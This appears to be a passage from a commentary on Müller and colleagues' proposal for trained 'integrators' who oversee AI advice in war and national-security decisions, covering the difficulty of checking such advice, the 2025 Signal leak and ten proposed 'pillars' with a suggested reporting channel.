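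AI advice on starting a war is especially hard to check. A government that attacks first because software predicted an invasion can never find out whether the invasion would have happened. By contrast, a broken code can come to light when the enemy acts on the messages it reads. The few past decisions to start a war are even less useful for training because each new decision usually involves a different enemy. Integrators cannot test a display on hundreds of users, because the real users are a head of government and a few advisers. Those users can also overrule or dismiss an integrator who objects, which discourages integrators from speaking up.

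One example from Müller and colleagues involves no AI. In 2025, senior US officials discussed a coming attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. The encryption worked, but the officials accidentally included a journalist because one of their phones had stored the wrong number for a contact. Müller and colleagues are confident that trained integrators would have spotted the danger of using a public app on an ordinary phone. The integrators probably would have, but the officials would also have had to ask them and accept the answer.

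To guide integrators, Müller and colleagues propose ten "pillars", which range from defining the problem to planning for an emergency shutdown. They illustrate the pillars with a hypothetical language model, so there is no evidence yet that following them prevents mistakes. The pillars would also do little to help an integrator whom a minister can dismiss for raising a problem. Governments could give integrators a way to report concerns to someone outside the minister's staff, and require them to record what they tell leaders about the system's weaknesses. In the Minab case, such a record would have shown whether anyone had warned staff that Maven might not flag old data.
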